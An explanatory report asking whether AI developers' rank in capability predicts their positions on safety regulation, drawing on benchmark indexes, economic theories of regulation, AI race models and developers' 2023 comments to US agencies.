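# Does an AI developer's rank in the capability race predict its stance on safety rules?

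## The question, the ranking of developers and the records of what they asked for

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and since 2023 they have been actively involved in shaping the laws that would govern them. Legislators and agencies in the United States and Europe have proposed rules that would require developers to publish their safety plans, let outsiders test their models, or get permission before releasing one. The developers have responded with official comments, letters, lobbyists and political donations. They have fought some of these rules and asked for others, and some of the requests for rules came from the companies with the best models.

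Critics see those requests as competitive strategy. A safety rule costs every developer something, but it may cost weaker ones more, and a company can profit from a burden that falls harder on its rivals (economists call this raising rivals' costs). If that motive drives the requests, a developer's capability rank (its place when developers are ordered by their best public model) should predict its position on safety rules, with leaders asking for rules and followers resisting them.

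People who believe the leaders' stated reasons often reply that the developer with the strongest model sees its dangers first. Self-interest and alarm would both lead the leaders to ask for rules, so a correlation between rank and position cannot show which one motivates them. Others doubt that the correlation exists, because they think a firm's convictions or business model decide what it asks for. If they are right, a developer should keep its position when its rank changes.

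The answer matters to anyone deciding how much weight to give a developer's stance on safety rules. A legislator who learns that a leading AI company supports her bill may take this as evidence that the danger is real and the bill workable. If support merely reflects rank, she can learn about the company's place in the market from the endorsement but little about the bill, and she should discount a lower-ranked developer's objections for the same reason. A citizen who reads that a company "wants to be regulated" faces the same problem with less information.

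### The eight developers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google develops Gemini, mostly in its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for Llama, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It has since moved away from this approach with the Muse Wonder series, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents as the company's most capable models. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, notes that both models in the series are proprietary.

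xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes Grok and now goes by the name SpaceXAI. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers and also trains models itself, among them the small Phi series. Mistral is French and releases many open-weight models; Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes its pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Cohere, a Canadian company, sells its Command models mainly to businesses.

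The comparison excludes Chinese developers because they rarely take recorded positions on American or European bills, and without those positions they cannot help show whether rank predicts stance. They are excluded even though models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored above xAI's best on one of the main indexes in mid-2026. The ranks below therefore cover only the eight developers compared.

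### How capability is ranked

No single test settles which model is best, so the published rankings combine many tests or many opinions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and draws on 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The difficulty is that few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI handles this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is

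σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Fitting the formula to all known results at once gives every model a place on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

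A single number can roughly summarize a model's ability because benchmarks tend to rank models in similar orders. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean an identical order. Even for benchmarks on different subjects, the median was 0.68.

The Intelligence Index is simpler. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, runs nine evaluations and takes a weighted average. Knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter of the score. Questions that are private or have withheld answers now carry 60% of the weight, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test. When the current version came out in October 2026, six models each led at least one of the nine evaluations.

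Arena (2026) ranks models by head-to-head votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Its text ranking is based on more than nine million votes and is narrower than the other two, since it measures which model is best at everyday chat.

None of these measures a company's revenue, size or market share. Microsoft is among the largest companies in the world, but its own models rank near the bottom of the eight. Market share can also differ from rank because of price. The top model of November 2026 costs $26.54 per test task (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), while Meta's small Muse Ember costs $0.14 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), and a customer with routine work may sensibly buy the cheaper one. The difference between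 size and rank matters for the test because the burden of a rule may depend more on how many lawyers and engineers a company employs than on how good its model is. A large follower such as Microsoft can bear costs that a small one cannot.

### Rank at five dates

The table gives each developer's rank among the eight, with its best public model's score in brackets. Mid-year means 30 June, and August 2024 means 31 August. The scores for the first three dates come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and those for mid-2026 come from a later Epoch AI list. The November order follows Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), whose scale is unrelated to Epoch AI's. A dash marks a developer with no rank for that date.

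| Developer | Mid-2023 | August 2024 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 (125.8) | 4 (128.9) | 1 (148.8) | 1 (161.3) | 2 (62) |
| Anthropic | 2 (121.5) | 3 (130.0) | 3 (143.1) | 2 (161.0) | 1 (65) |
| Google | – | 1 (132.3) | 2 (146.2) | 3 (155.1) | 3 (60) |
| Meta | 3 (109.0) | 6 (127.7) | 6 (132.7) | 4 (154.6) | below 3 (44) |
| xAI | – | 2 (130.4) | 4 (140.7) | 5 (148.9) | below 3 |
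| Mistral | – | 5 (128.3) | 5 (134.9) | – | below 3 (25) |
| Microsoft | – | 7 (122.3) | 7 (130.8) | – | – |
| Cohere | – | – | – | – | – |

Google had a public model in mid-2023, PaLM 2, but Epoch AI's list has no score for it. Arena places it well below the GPT-4 of that March. The August 2024 scores for xAI and Mistral belong to slightly later versions of Grok-2 and Mistral Large 2, so they may be too high. In the last column, OpenAI's 62 is its previous model's 57 plus the five-point gain that Artificial Analysis reports. Mistral's 25 is less reliable than the other scores because it comes from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article by AI agents for a French news site. Cohere has no score on either index, but Arena's voters put its best model of early 2025 above Meta's and below Mistral's.

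The ranks are less certain than they look. Epoch AI gives an uncertainty range for nearly every score, and one reasonable test counts a developer as measurably behind, and so a follower, if its range ends below the start of the leader's. By that test, there were no followers in August 2024, the month California's legislature voted on its first AI safety bill. Google, the leader, had a range of 125.2 to 134.0, and every other developer's score or range reached into it, though Microsoft's only barely did. Describing the fight over that bill as leaders against followers therefore requires other evidence.

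By mid-2025 the field had spread out. OpenAI's range began at 146.9, and only Google's overlapped it. Anthropic's ended at 145.1, which made Anthropic a follower at that date. Nine days later xAI released Grok 4, which scored 147.4 and moved the company from fourth place to second. In mid-2026 OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.3 points, with Google and Meta inside the margin of error and xAI outside it. When Epoch AI re-estimated its index in September 2026, the same two leading models switched places, with Anthropic's at 163 and OpenAI's at 162.

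Leads have also become short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the Epoch index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. A bill can spend most of a year in a legislature, so a developer may be the leader when it writes its first letter on the bill but a follower by the time it writes its last. A fair test therefore has to match each stated position with the developer's rank on the date it was stated.

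### Where the indexes disagree

The choice of index can change who leads. On 22 November 2026, five days after the table's last column, Google's models held the first three places on Arena, Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth and Anthropic's best model was fifth. OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen. But those fifteen models were within 34 rating points of each other. On the usual chess scale, the first would beat the fifteenth in about 55% of votes, so Arena's order at the top reflects small differences in what people like in a chat. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 206 professional tasks, from chip design to law, and put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first.

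The rankings for August 2024 differ in a similar way. Arena's votes rank that month's best models in the order OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Mistral, while the Epoch index ranks them Google, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta. The same four developers lead both lists, but their order within the top four is close to arbitrary.

A developer's rank can also change when an index is revised. In mid-October 2026, Chen reported that Meta's Muse Wonder Full had scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only one Anthropic model. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis added new, harder tests to the index. Anthropic and OpenAI then held the top five places, with GPT-6 Astra at 57, and a Google model came next at 50, which left Meta fourth among developers at best. Mistral Large 4 fell similarly. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large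 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it scored 38 on the older version, already behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

xAI is the hardest of the eight to place. It was fifth on the Epoch index in mid-2026, yet by 12 August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), its new model had drawn level with OpenAI's and trailed only Anthropic's. By November it was out of the top three again.

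The data support only a rough grouping. OpenAI, Anthropic and, since 2024, Google have stayed at or near the front on most measures. Mistral, Microsoft and Cohere have been behind, though Mistral was a partial exception in the crowded summer of 2024. Meta and xAI have moved back and forth, which makes them especially useful cases because, if rank drives what a company asks for, their positions on safety rules should have changed too. The data are not precise enough to support an argument that depends on whether Anthropic or OpenAI was first in a given month.

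### Rules in order of strictness

"Safety rules" covers very different duties, and a company may support one and oppose another. Three kinds matter here, ranked from mild to severe by how much control the developer gives up.

A transparency rule requires a developer to publish its safety plans and report incidents. The company still decides what is safe enough, and a company that already publishes such a plan loses little under the rule. An evaluation rule requires a developer to have its models or safety practices tested or audited, usually by outsiders, who can contradict the company's own account. The testing may also delay a product. A licensing rule gives the state the final decision, either by requiring a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model or by letting a government block a release.

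A company's support for a mild rule is weak evidence that it would support a strict one. It may even support the mild rule to prevent the strict one, since a legislature that has just passed a disclosure law may see less need to require audits. Some federal proposals would also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter, so a company can support a national transparency rule chiefly because it would cancel a stricter state rule. Many bills impose more than one kind of duty. It makes sense to classify such a bill by its strictest duty, and then to check which clauses a company objected to.

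### What counts as a stance

A developer's stance is its recorded position on a specific rule: support, oppose, neutral, or support if amended. Five sorts of record reveal one.

- **Comment filings.** A government agency that wants views on a policy opens a comment docket, a public file of written responses, and a developer's filing there sets out in its own words what it wants the agency to do.
- **Letters on bills.** A letter to a legislator or governor usually names the bill and often the clauses at issue, and its date shows which draft the company had in front of it.
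- **Lobbying reports.** These disclose how much a company spent and on which bills, though often without the side it took.
- **Signatures.** When a government or regulator offers a voluntary code, the list of signatories shows which companies accepted its terms and which declined.
- **Election money.** Donations to political committees show which candidates a company or its executives want in office, and sometimes which bill's sponsor they want out.

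Letters and filings are the most exact of these, but they take little effort to write. Spending money is a bigger commitment, so it may be better evidence of how much a company cares, though it shows less precisely what the company wants. Where a company's letters and spending suggest different positions, the record should include both.

A general call for "regulation" does not count as a stance. An executive who tells a hearing that AI needs sensible rules has accepted no duty, deadline or penalty, and could later oppose every bill on offer without contradiction. Critics can also read such a statement as a leader inviting rules that will hurt its rivals, while defenders can read it as honest concern, and the wording doesn't show which reading is right. A letter that asks a governor to sign or veto a particular bill commits the company to a position that others can check.

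"Support if amended" is hard to classify because the amendments matter more than the label a company puts on its letter. Some amendments repair a definition, while others remove the part that would have changed the company's behaviour. A developer that will support a testing bill only if the testing becomes voluntary has, in substance, opposed an evaluation rule.

A company's silence on a safety rule doesn't show that it opposes the rule, and it counts as neutrality only if the company has declared itself neutral. A trade association's letter is poor evidence of any single member's position, because the association writes for many companies and they may disagree.

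## Why a leader might want rules, and why it might not

Critics of the leading AI developers mostly rely on the theory of raising rivals' costs, whether or not they name it. The theory can apply even if no one lies about danger. It depends on how a rule's costs are spread across firms (the rule's incidence), and a developer's capability rank is an imperfect guide to that.

### How a cost can raise profits

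*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a large firm can hurt its competitors. The firm can sell below cost until smaller rivals give up, but it loses money faster than they do and may never earn it back. Or it can raise their costs. Firms with higher costs quickly cut their output, the price rises, and the large firm gains even if nobody leaves the market. The large firm may not have to spend much to do this. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

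Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. The dominant firm serves the demand that the fringe leaves unmet (its residual demand). If a rule raises everyone's costs, the fringe supplies less at each price, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. Its profit rises if the price increases by more than its own average cost does.

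Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1987, stated this condition formally. Let a be the strictness of the rule, x the dominant firm's output, C its total cost, D market demand, S the fringe's supply and p the price. A stricter rule is profitable for the dominant firm if

S_a ÷ (D_p − S_p) > C_a ÷ x,

where a subscript marks a rate of change, so that S_a is how fast the fringe's supply changes as the rule tightens. The left side is the rise in price if the dominant firm keeps its output fixed. The right side is the rise in its average cost.

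The inequality is easier to satisfy when customers cannot switch to another supplier. If a small price rise would make them switch, the dominant firm cannot raise its price much and is left with the cost of the rule. This matters in AI because a state or federal rule may not reach Chinese developers, some of which give their models away. An American rule that raises American prices could lead customers to switch to those models, and then even a leader that the rule burdens only lightly might lose.

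### Two firms and one rule

A small example shows how much depends on incidence. Two developers sell the same service. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. The leader's better technology gives it a cost of 20 per unit, against 30 for the follower. Each firm picks its best output given the other's, which for the leader works out at

q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂) ÷ 3,

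where c₁ is its own unit cost and c₂ its rival's. The follower's formula is the same with the two costs swapped. In this setup a firm's profit per unit equals the number of units it sells, so its total profit is its output squared. Without any rule, the leader produces 30 and earns 900, and the follower produces 20 and earns 400.

The table shows three rules that each add 10 to the two unit costs combined but divide that 10 differently.

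| Rule | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 400 | 50 |
| Adds 2 to the leader's cost, 8 to the follower's | 982 | 235 | 53.3 |
| Adds 8 to the leader's cost, 2 to the follower's | 642 | 455 | 53.3 |
| Adds 5 to each | 803 | 336 | 53.3 |

Customers pay the same price under all three rules. An equal burden hurts both the leader and the follower, but each gains when the burden falls mostly on the other, the leader by about 82 and the follower by about 55.

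In the output formula, a rise in a firm's own cost reduces its output by twice as much as an equal rise in its rival's cost increases it, so a firm gains only if its rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. Salop and Scheffman's condition gives the same answer. If the leader holds its output at 30, the follower responds to a cost increase of 8 by producing 4 fewer units, and the price rises by 4, half the follower's cost increase. The leader gains because the price rises by more than its own cost increase of 2. The factor of two comes from this example's two firms and straight-line demand, and other markets would have other thresholds.

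The condition does not depend on the starting costs of 20 and 30, so being the leader or the follower does not in itself make a developer favor or oppose regulation. Each wants a rule that burdens mainly the other.

### Costs that do not grow with sales

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed. A developer has to write a safety plan, hire auditors and keep lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can profit from raising fixed costs if this drives a competitor out, even when every firm bears the increase equally. The competitor's exit matters because an ordinary fixed cost has no effect on how much a firm produces.

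In the example, suppose both developers must pay a compliance cost F, which they can avoid only by leaving the market. The follower earns 400 before paying it, so it leaves if F is above 400. The leader then has a monopoly and earns 1,600 minus F, which is more than its original 900 only if F is below 700. A cost between 400 and 700 therefore helps the leader. A lower cost reduces both firms' profits, and a higher one exceeds what the leader gains from the monopoly.

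The follower might leave at a lower compliance cost, F. Hviid and Olczak argue that a firm would seek such a cost only if it planned to stay and take over the market, and that its rival can infer this. A follower that expects the leader to expand to a monopolist's output of 40 can earn at most 225 before compliance costs, so any F above 225 could drive it out. By the same reasoning, if the follower can bring about the rule, an F between roughly 506 and 825 could drive the leader out and leave the follower richer than before. Hviid and Olczak find that a less efficient firm can exclude a more efficient one in this way as long as the gap between their costs is not too large.

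David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, has made an accusation of this kind about fixed costs. It is more plausible when the threatened competitors are start-ups than when they are the eight developers compared here. In the example, no one leaves the market unless compliance costs more than half of the follower's profit. A duty to publish a safety plan is unlikely to take that share of Microsoft's or Meta's profit, whatever their rank, though it could matter a lot to a company with thirty employees.

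Whether a rule burdens the leader or the follower more depends on what it requires and whom it covers. A leader that already publishes safety plans and pays outside testers can meet a rule requiring both at little extra cost, while a follower that does neither must start from nothing. But many AI bills apply only above a size threshold, which the EU's AI Act bases on the amount of computation used in training and the California bill of 2024 based on the amount of money invested. If a threshold covers the leader but not the follower, then on the logic of the example the follower should favour the rule. Critics who say that a rule burdens small developers therefore have to show that it applies to those developers.

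### Who would win the fight over the rule

A company that would profit from a rule may still fail to get it, because the companies that would lose can lobby too. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, treated lobbying as an auction. Each side will spend up to what it stands to gain or lose, and the legislature sides with the higher bidder, so a rule passes only if its winners gain more than its losers lose.

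By that standard, the rule that adds 2 to the leader's cost and 8 to the follower's should fail, because the leader would spend up to 82 to pass it and the follower up to 165 to stop it. A rule that fell on the follower alone would have to add more than 12 to its unit cost before the leader could outbid the follower. A compliance cost of 450 would drive the follower out, but the follower would still win the auction, since it would lose 400 and the leader would gain only 250. If a licensing office refused the follower a licence at no cost to the leader, the leader would gain 700 and win easily. The auction therefore favours rules that exclude a competitor over rules that only raise its costs.

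Potential entrants cost less to exclude than established firms. Salop and colleagues point out that an established firm has already sunk money into its business and will fight hard to keep its profits, whereas a potential entrant has less to lose and will bid less to prevent its exclusion. A leader trying to spend as little as possible on excluding competitors would therefore aim its rules at future start-ups before established rivals such as Meta.

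The model treats a legislature as an auction, which is unrealistic, and it leaves out consumers by assuming that they cannot organise. It also doesn't allow for a losing side choosing not to fight. Even so, the model implies that critics of the leaders must explain why a rich follower did not stop a rule that would cost it far more than the leader would gain.

Salop and colleagues also suggest a way to test the charge of self-interest. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in extra profit, that explanation is wrong. The test can rule out self-interest but cannot confirm it. A rule that raises rivals' costs may also correct a market failure, so a rule is not bad just because a leader would profit from it.

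### Keeping newcomers out

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the usual source for the idea that companies capture their regulators. Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. If an industry got cash from the state, new firms would enter to share it, whereas a limit on entry protects the profits of existing firms. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry, and pointed to American aviation, where the regulator had approved no new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

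Stigler's theory and the theory of raising rivals' costs make different predictions, though people often confuse them. Stigler's theory is mostly about an industry acting against outsiders, so it implies that established AI developers, both leaders and followers, should support a licensing rule that keeps others out. The theory of raising rivals' costs implies that established developers should disagree about such a rule. If OpenAI and Meta take opposite sides on a licensing bill, that is evidence against the simple version of Stigler's theory but not against the theory of raising rivals' costs.

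Stigler also argued that large firms can get only so much from politics, because legislators consider the number of firms as well as their size, which gives small firms more influence there than in the market. When the United States restricted oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Exemptions for small AI developers fit this pattern, and they weaken a leader's reason for wanting the rule.

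The theory has held up only in part. Critics writing in ProMarket note that Stigler claimed only a "modicum" of evidence for it. They add that in the 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed much of the regulation the theory was supposed to explain, in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications. The theory holds that established firms obtain the regulation they want, so it does not easily explain why they lost it.

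Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how people can support the same law out of self-interest or sincere belief. Baptists want bars to close on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers want the same thing because they sell illegal liquor while the bars are shut. Yandle came to this view after reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some feared he would succeed.

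In AI, the bootleggers would be companies that profit from a safety rule, and the Baptists would be people who fear what the technology could do. The analogy is imperfect because one company can be both. Its founders may believe that advanced AI is dangerous while its finance department notices that the rule will hurt a competitor. In that case the company has no single true motive. Observers can learn more from what it does when its convictions and interests conflict, for instance when a rule would cost it much more than its rivals.

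### What companies did in other industries

Stigler studied the best documented of the older cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, trucks began to take freight from American railroads, and every state set limits on truck size and weight. The railroads clearly had an interest in weight limits, which cost them nothing. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

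Stigler then compared limits across the states. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were better, and where trucks were less of a threat to the railroads because the average rail journey was longer. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results suggest that the railroads' interests mattered, along with those of farmers and of anyone who had to pay for damaged roads.

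Other cases involve competitors within one industry. Salop and Scheffman cite an analysis of American coal mining in which an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for every mine, but most for small mines that relied more on labour than on machinery. Hviid and Olczak point to makers of brand-name drugs, who lobbied in the 1970s for regulation that would disadvantage generic producers.

The closest parallel to the charge against AI leaders comes from tobacco. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products, while smaller rivals opposed it. Limits on advertising and new products tend to protect the leading brand, so the split fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. But it would also fit if the largest firm simply had the most to gain from a settled relationship with its regulator, and a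 single case cannot separate the two explanations. Philip Morris was also both the largest cigarette company and the one with the strongest brand, which may not be true of the largest companies in AI, such as Microsoft.

Amanda Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) applies similar reasoning to climate policy, where a company may support a costly rule because its competitors would pay more. An electricity company that burns gas, for example, could gain from a carbon price if its main competitor burns coal. Whether a company gains depends on how much carbon it emits compared with its competitors, so a small firm can benefit too.

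These episodes show that companies sometimes seek rules that hurt their competitors. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because economists picked them to illustrate the theory. Salop and colleagues conceded in 1984 that there was little decisive evidence that this motive alone explained any such law.

### When the danger is real

The discussion so far treats safety rules only as a burden. If AI could cause a disaster that would also hurt its developers, a company has another reason to want rules, and that reason depends differently on its rank.

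Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets it out in equations. Each developer has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance that the world avoids disaster. For each developer, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and seeing someone else win safely is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between developers.

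Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the follower must choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. That means accepting a greater chance of disaster, so at some point overtaking is no longer worthwhile. The highest safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is

s = Δ ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a big lead can afford to be careful because it has slack. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and disaster follows four times in five.

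If a government forces both developers to full safety, the order of the race stays the same, so the leader still wins. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 1, and the follower's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Both should support the rule, though the leader has more to gain. The follower becomes indifferent only when enmity reaches 1, meaning that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A leader needs the rule most in a close race, because a leader far in front can be safe without it. Leads in AI have become short, so on this account the developers near the front have a strong reason to want binding rules, even if they care only about themselves.

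*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than top speed. Once the more capable firm's progress exceeds that of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

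In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing equilibrium," the follower always races. The leader may race for a while, but then pauses until its rival or safety research catches up, giving up its advantage in order to survive. Only the most capable model creates risk, so the follower can race without adding to the danger as long as it stays behind, while the leader controls the level of danger. If safety research is too far behind, however, waiting isn't worthwhile and the leader keeps racing.

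Whether anyone slows down depends on how large the risk is. Fudenberg and Koh sum it up in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint by both firms is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium and all-out racing does not.

In one illustration, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level would both be better off if they both slowed down, but a leader facing a rival that always races does slightly worse by slowing down first (a payoff of 0.3396 against 0.3448). A binding rule would help both firms here because it would assure each that the other will slow down too, an assurance neither can give by itself. At low risk, both would rather race, so neither should want the rule.

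An older model has a similar middle zone, though it has no leader or follower. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of developers who could work safely or cut corners to go faster. When the prize was near and cutting corners made a developer 1.5 times as fast, a rule against it helped only if the risk of a setback was between about 33% and 78%. Below that range the developers were better off taking the risk, and above it they mostly behaved safely anyway. So a developer's estimate of the danger might predict its stance on rules better than its rank does.

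The models also suggest that a developer's rank affects which kind of rule it would want. A follower would benefit from a pause that stops only the leader, because it could catch up in the meantime. A leader would prefer a limit on everyone. A licensing rule for AI models above a certain capability could suit either one, because it may hold back only the leader at first but will also stop the follower once it reaches the same capability.

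Race models disagree about transparency. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms struggle to restrain themselves when they can hide progress on unreleased models, because a firm can build up a lasting lead before its rival notices. Both firms might therefore gain from a rule that opens their internal work to outsiders. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that telling developers where they stand can make a disaster more likely, because a developer that learns it is only just behind may cut corners to get in front. The results differ partly because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's newer model can respond to what they learn by slowing down again, while firms in the older model choose their level of safety only once.

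### Who builds the model and who adapts it

Rank may matter less than a company's place in the supply chain. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, say for medical use. The two share the revenue, and both can invest in safety.

A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. The developer knows that the specialist must meet the standard whatever the developer does, so it spends less on safety and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and raise both their profits, because each can count on the other to do its part.

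Neither company in this model is a leader or a follower, but the result can still help predict stances. In many of the cases that Laufer and colleagues examined, the developer was better off when the rule covered only specialists. Any company that builds general models, whatever its rank, might therefore prefer rules on how people use AI to rules on how developers build it. A company that mainly adapts other companies' models should prefer the reverse. Microsoft does both, so its stance could depend on which side of its business a bill affects.

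### What each account predicts

The table compares these accounts with the view that companies act on conviction. Its predictions for the "raising rivals' costs" account are for a rule with no size threshold. A threshold that exempts followers would reverse those predictions.

| Account | Transparency rule | Evaluation rule | Licensing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Developers that already publish safety plans support it mildly | Developers that can test cheaply support it, and those facing much higher costs oppose it | Developers that expect approval support it if they expect rivals to be refused or delayed |
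| Barrier to entry (Stigler) | Little interest from any established developer | Leaders and followers support it if newcomers cannot afford the tests | Leaders and followers support it together |
| Slack in the race (Bova and colleagues) | Unclear, since knowledge of the rankings can increase the danger | Leaders support it strongly and followers less so, especially in a close race | As for evaluation, if every developer must meet the same standard |
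| Pacing (Fudenberg and Koh) | Both support disclosure of internal progress at intermediate risk | Both support tests of unreleased models at intermediate risk | Both support a common limit at intermediate risk and oppose it at low risk; followers prefer a pause that binds only the leader |
| Supply chain (Laufer and colleagues) | Model builders of any rank prefer that it cover companies that adapt models | Model builders of any rank prefer tests of particular uses | Model builders of any rank prefer licences for particular uses |
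| Conviction | A developer keeps its stance when its rank changes | A developer keeps its stance when its rank changes | A developer keeps its stance when its rank changes |

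## What developers told US agencies in 2023 and in 2025

The theories disagree most about licensing, and in May 2023 OpenAI, the developer with the top-ranked model, asked for it. GPT-4 was two months old when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at a US Senate hearing on AI oversight on 16 May (transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, 2023). He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (quoted by the news outlet Cheddar).

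The prepared statement was milder. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above some capability threshold. Developers would have their own staff and outsiders test those models before release, and would publish the results. The statement doesn't mention a new agency. The "or" also leaves open whether the government could refuse a model, which it could do under licensing but not if it only registered which models exist.

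Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy blueprint published nine days after the hearing, went further, endorsing Altman's call and asking for a new regulator to run the licensing system. To get a licence, a developer would have to give advance notice of large training runs, assess the model's risks, and have internal and external experts test it before release. Data centres that tested or ran such models would also need licences, with conditions on cybersecurity and physical security. They might also have to report customers whose computing use looked like a large training run.

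Microsoft had no ranked model of its own in mid-2023, so capability rank is a poor guide to its interests here. It had invested billions in OpenAI and built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use. If the law had required licensed data centres, Microsoft would have been well placed to rent them out. The blueprint partly addresses this concern, since Microsoft expected several vendors to qualify and wanted developers to be free to build their own facilities. Still, for 2023 it makes more sense to count Microsoft as a partner of the leader, OpenAI, than as a follower.

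### The June 2023 filings

In April, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, had asked for public comments on AI accountability, with 34 questions and a deadline of 12 June. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the report that followed, counted about 1,250 comments from individuals and about 175 from organisations. The public had different concerns from developers. NTIA found that nearly half of the individuals objected to companies training AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit.

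The table shows what four developers wanted. Microsoft's row combines its filing with the more detailed blueprint.

| Developer | Testing | Licensing | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risk assessment before release as a possible licence condition; outside testing left as an open question | Yes, for future models | None in the filing, though Altman had proposed one to the Senate |
| Microsoft | Internal and outside tests before release | Yes, for models and data centres | Yes |
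| Anthropic | Mandatory outside tests before release | No licence by name, but a halt for models that are too risky | None; an existing agency could run the tests |
| Google | Audits can help but are hard to carry out | Preferred existing regulators | Opposed |

Press accounts blurred some of these differences. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had both called for a new agency. Altman did call for one in his spoken testimony, but OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supports licensing without naming a body to do it.

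OpenAI suggested requiring a licence to create models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe." This threshold would rise as the most capable models improved. The leading developer would need a licence first, and a follower that merely caught up with GPT-4 might never need one, so the burden would initially fall on OpenAI. But GPT-4 could stay on sale without a licence, while anyone who wanted to overtake it would need permission. Which effect was larger would depend on how quickly the licensing office worked, since slow approvals would have protected GPT-4 from competitors.

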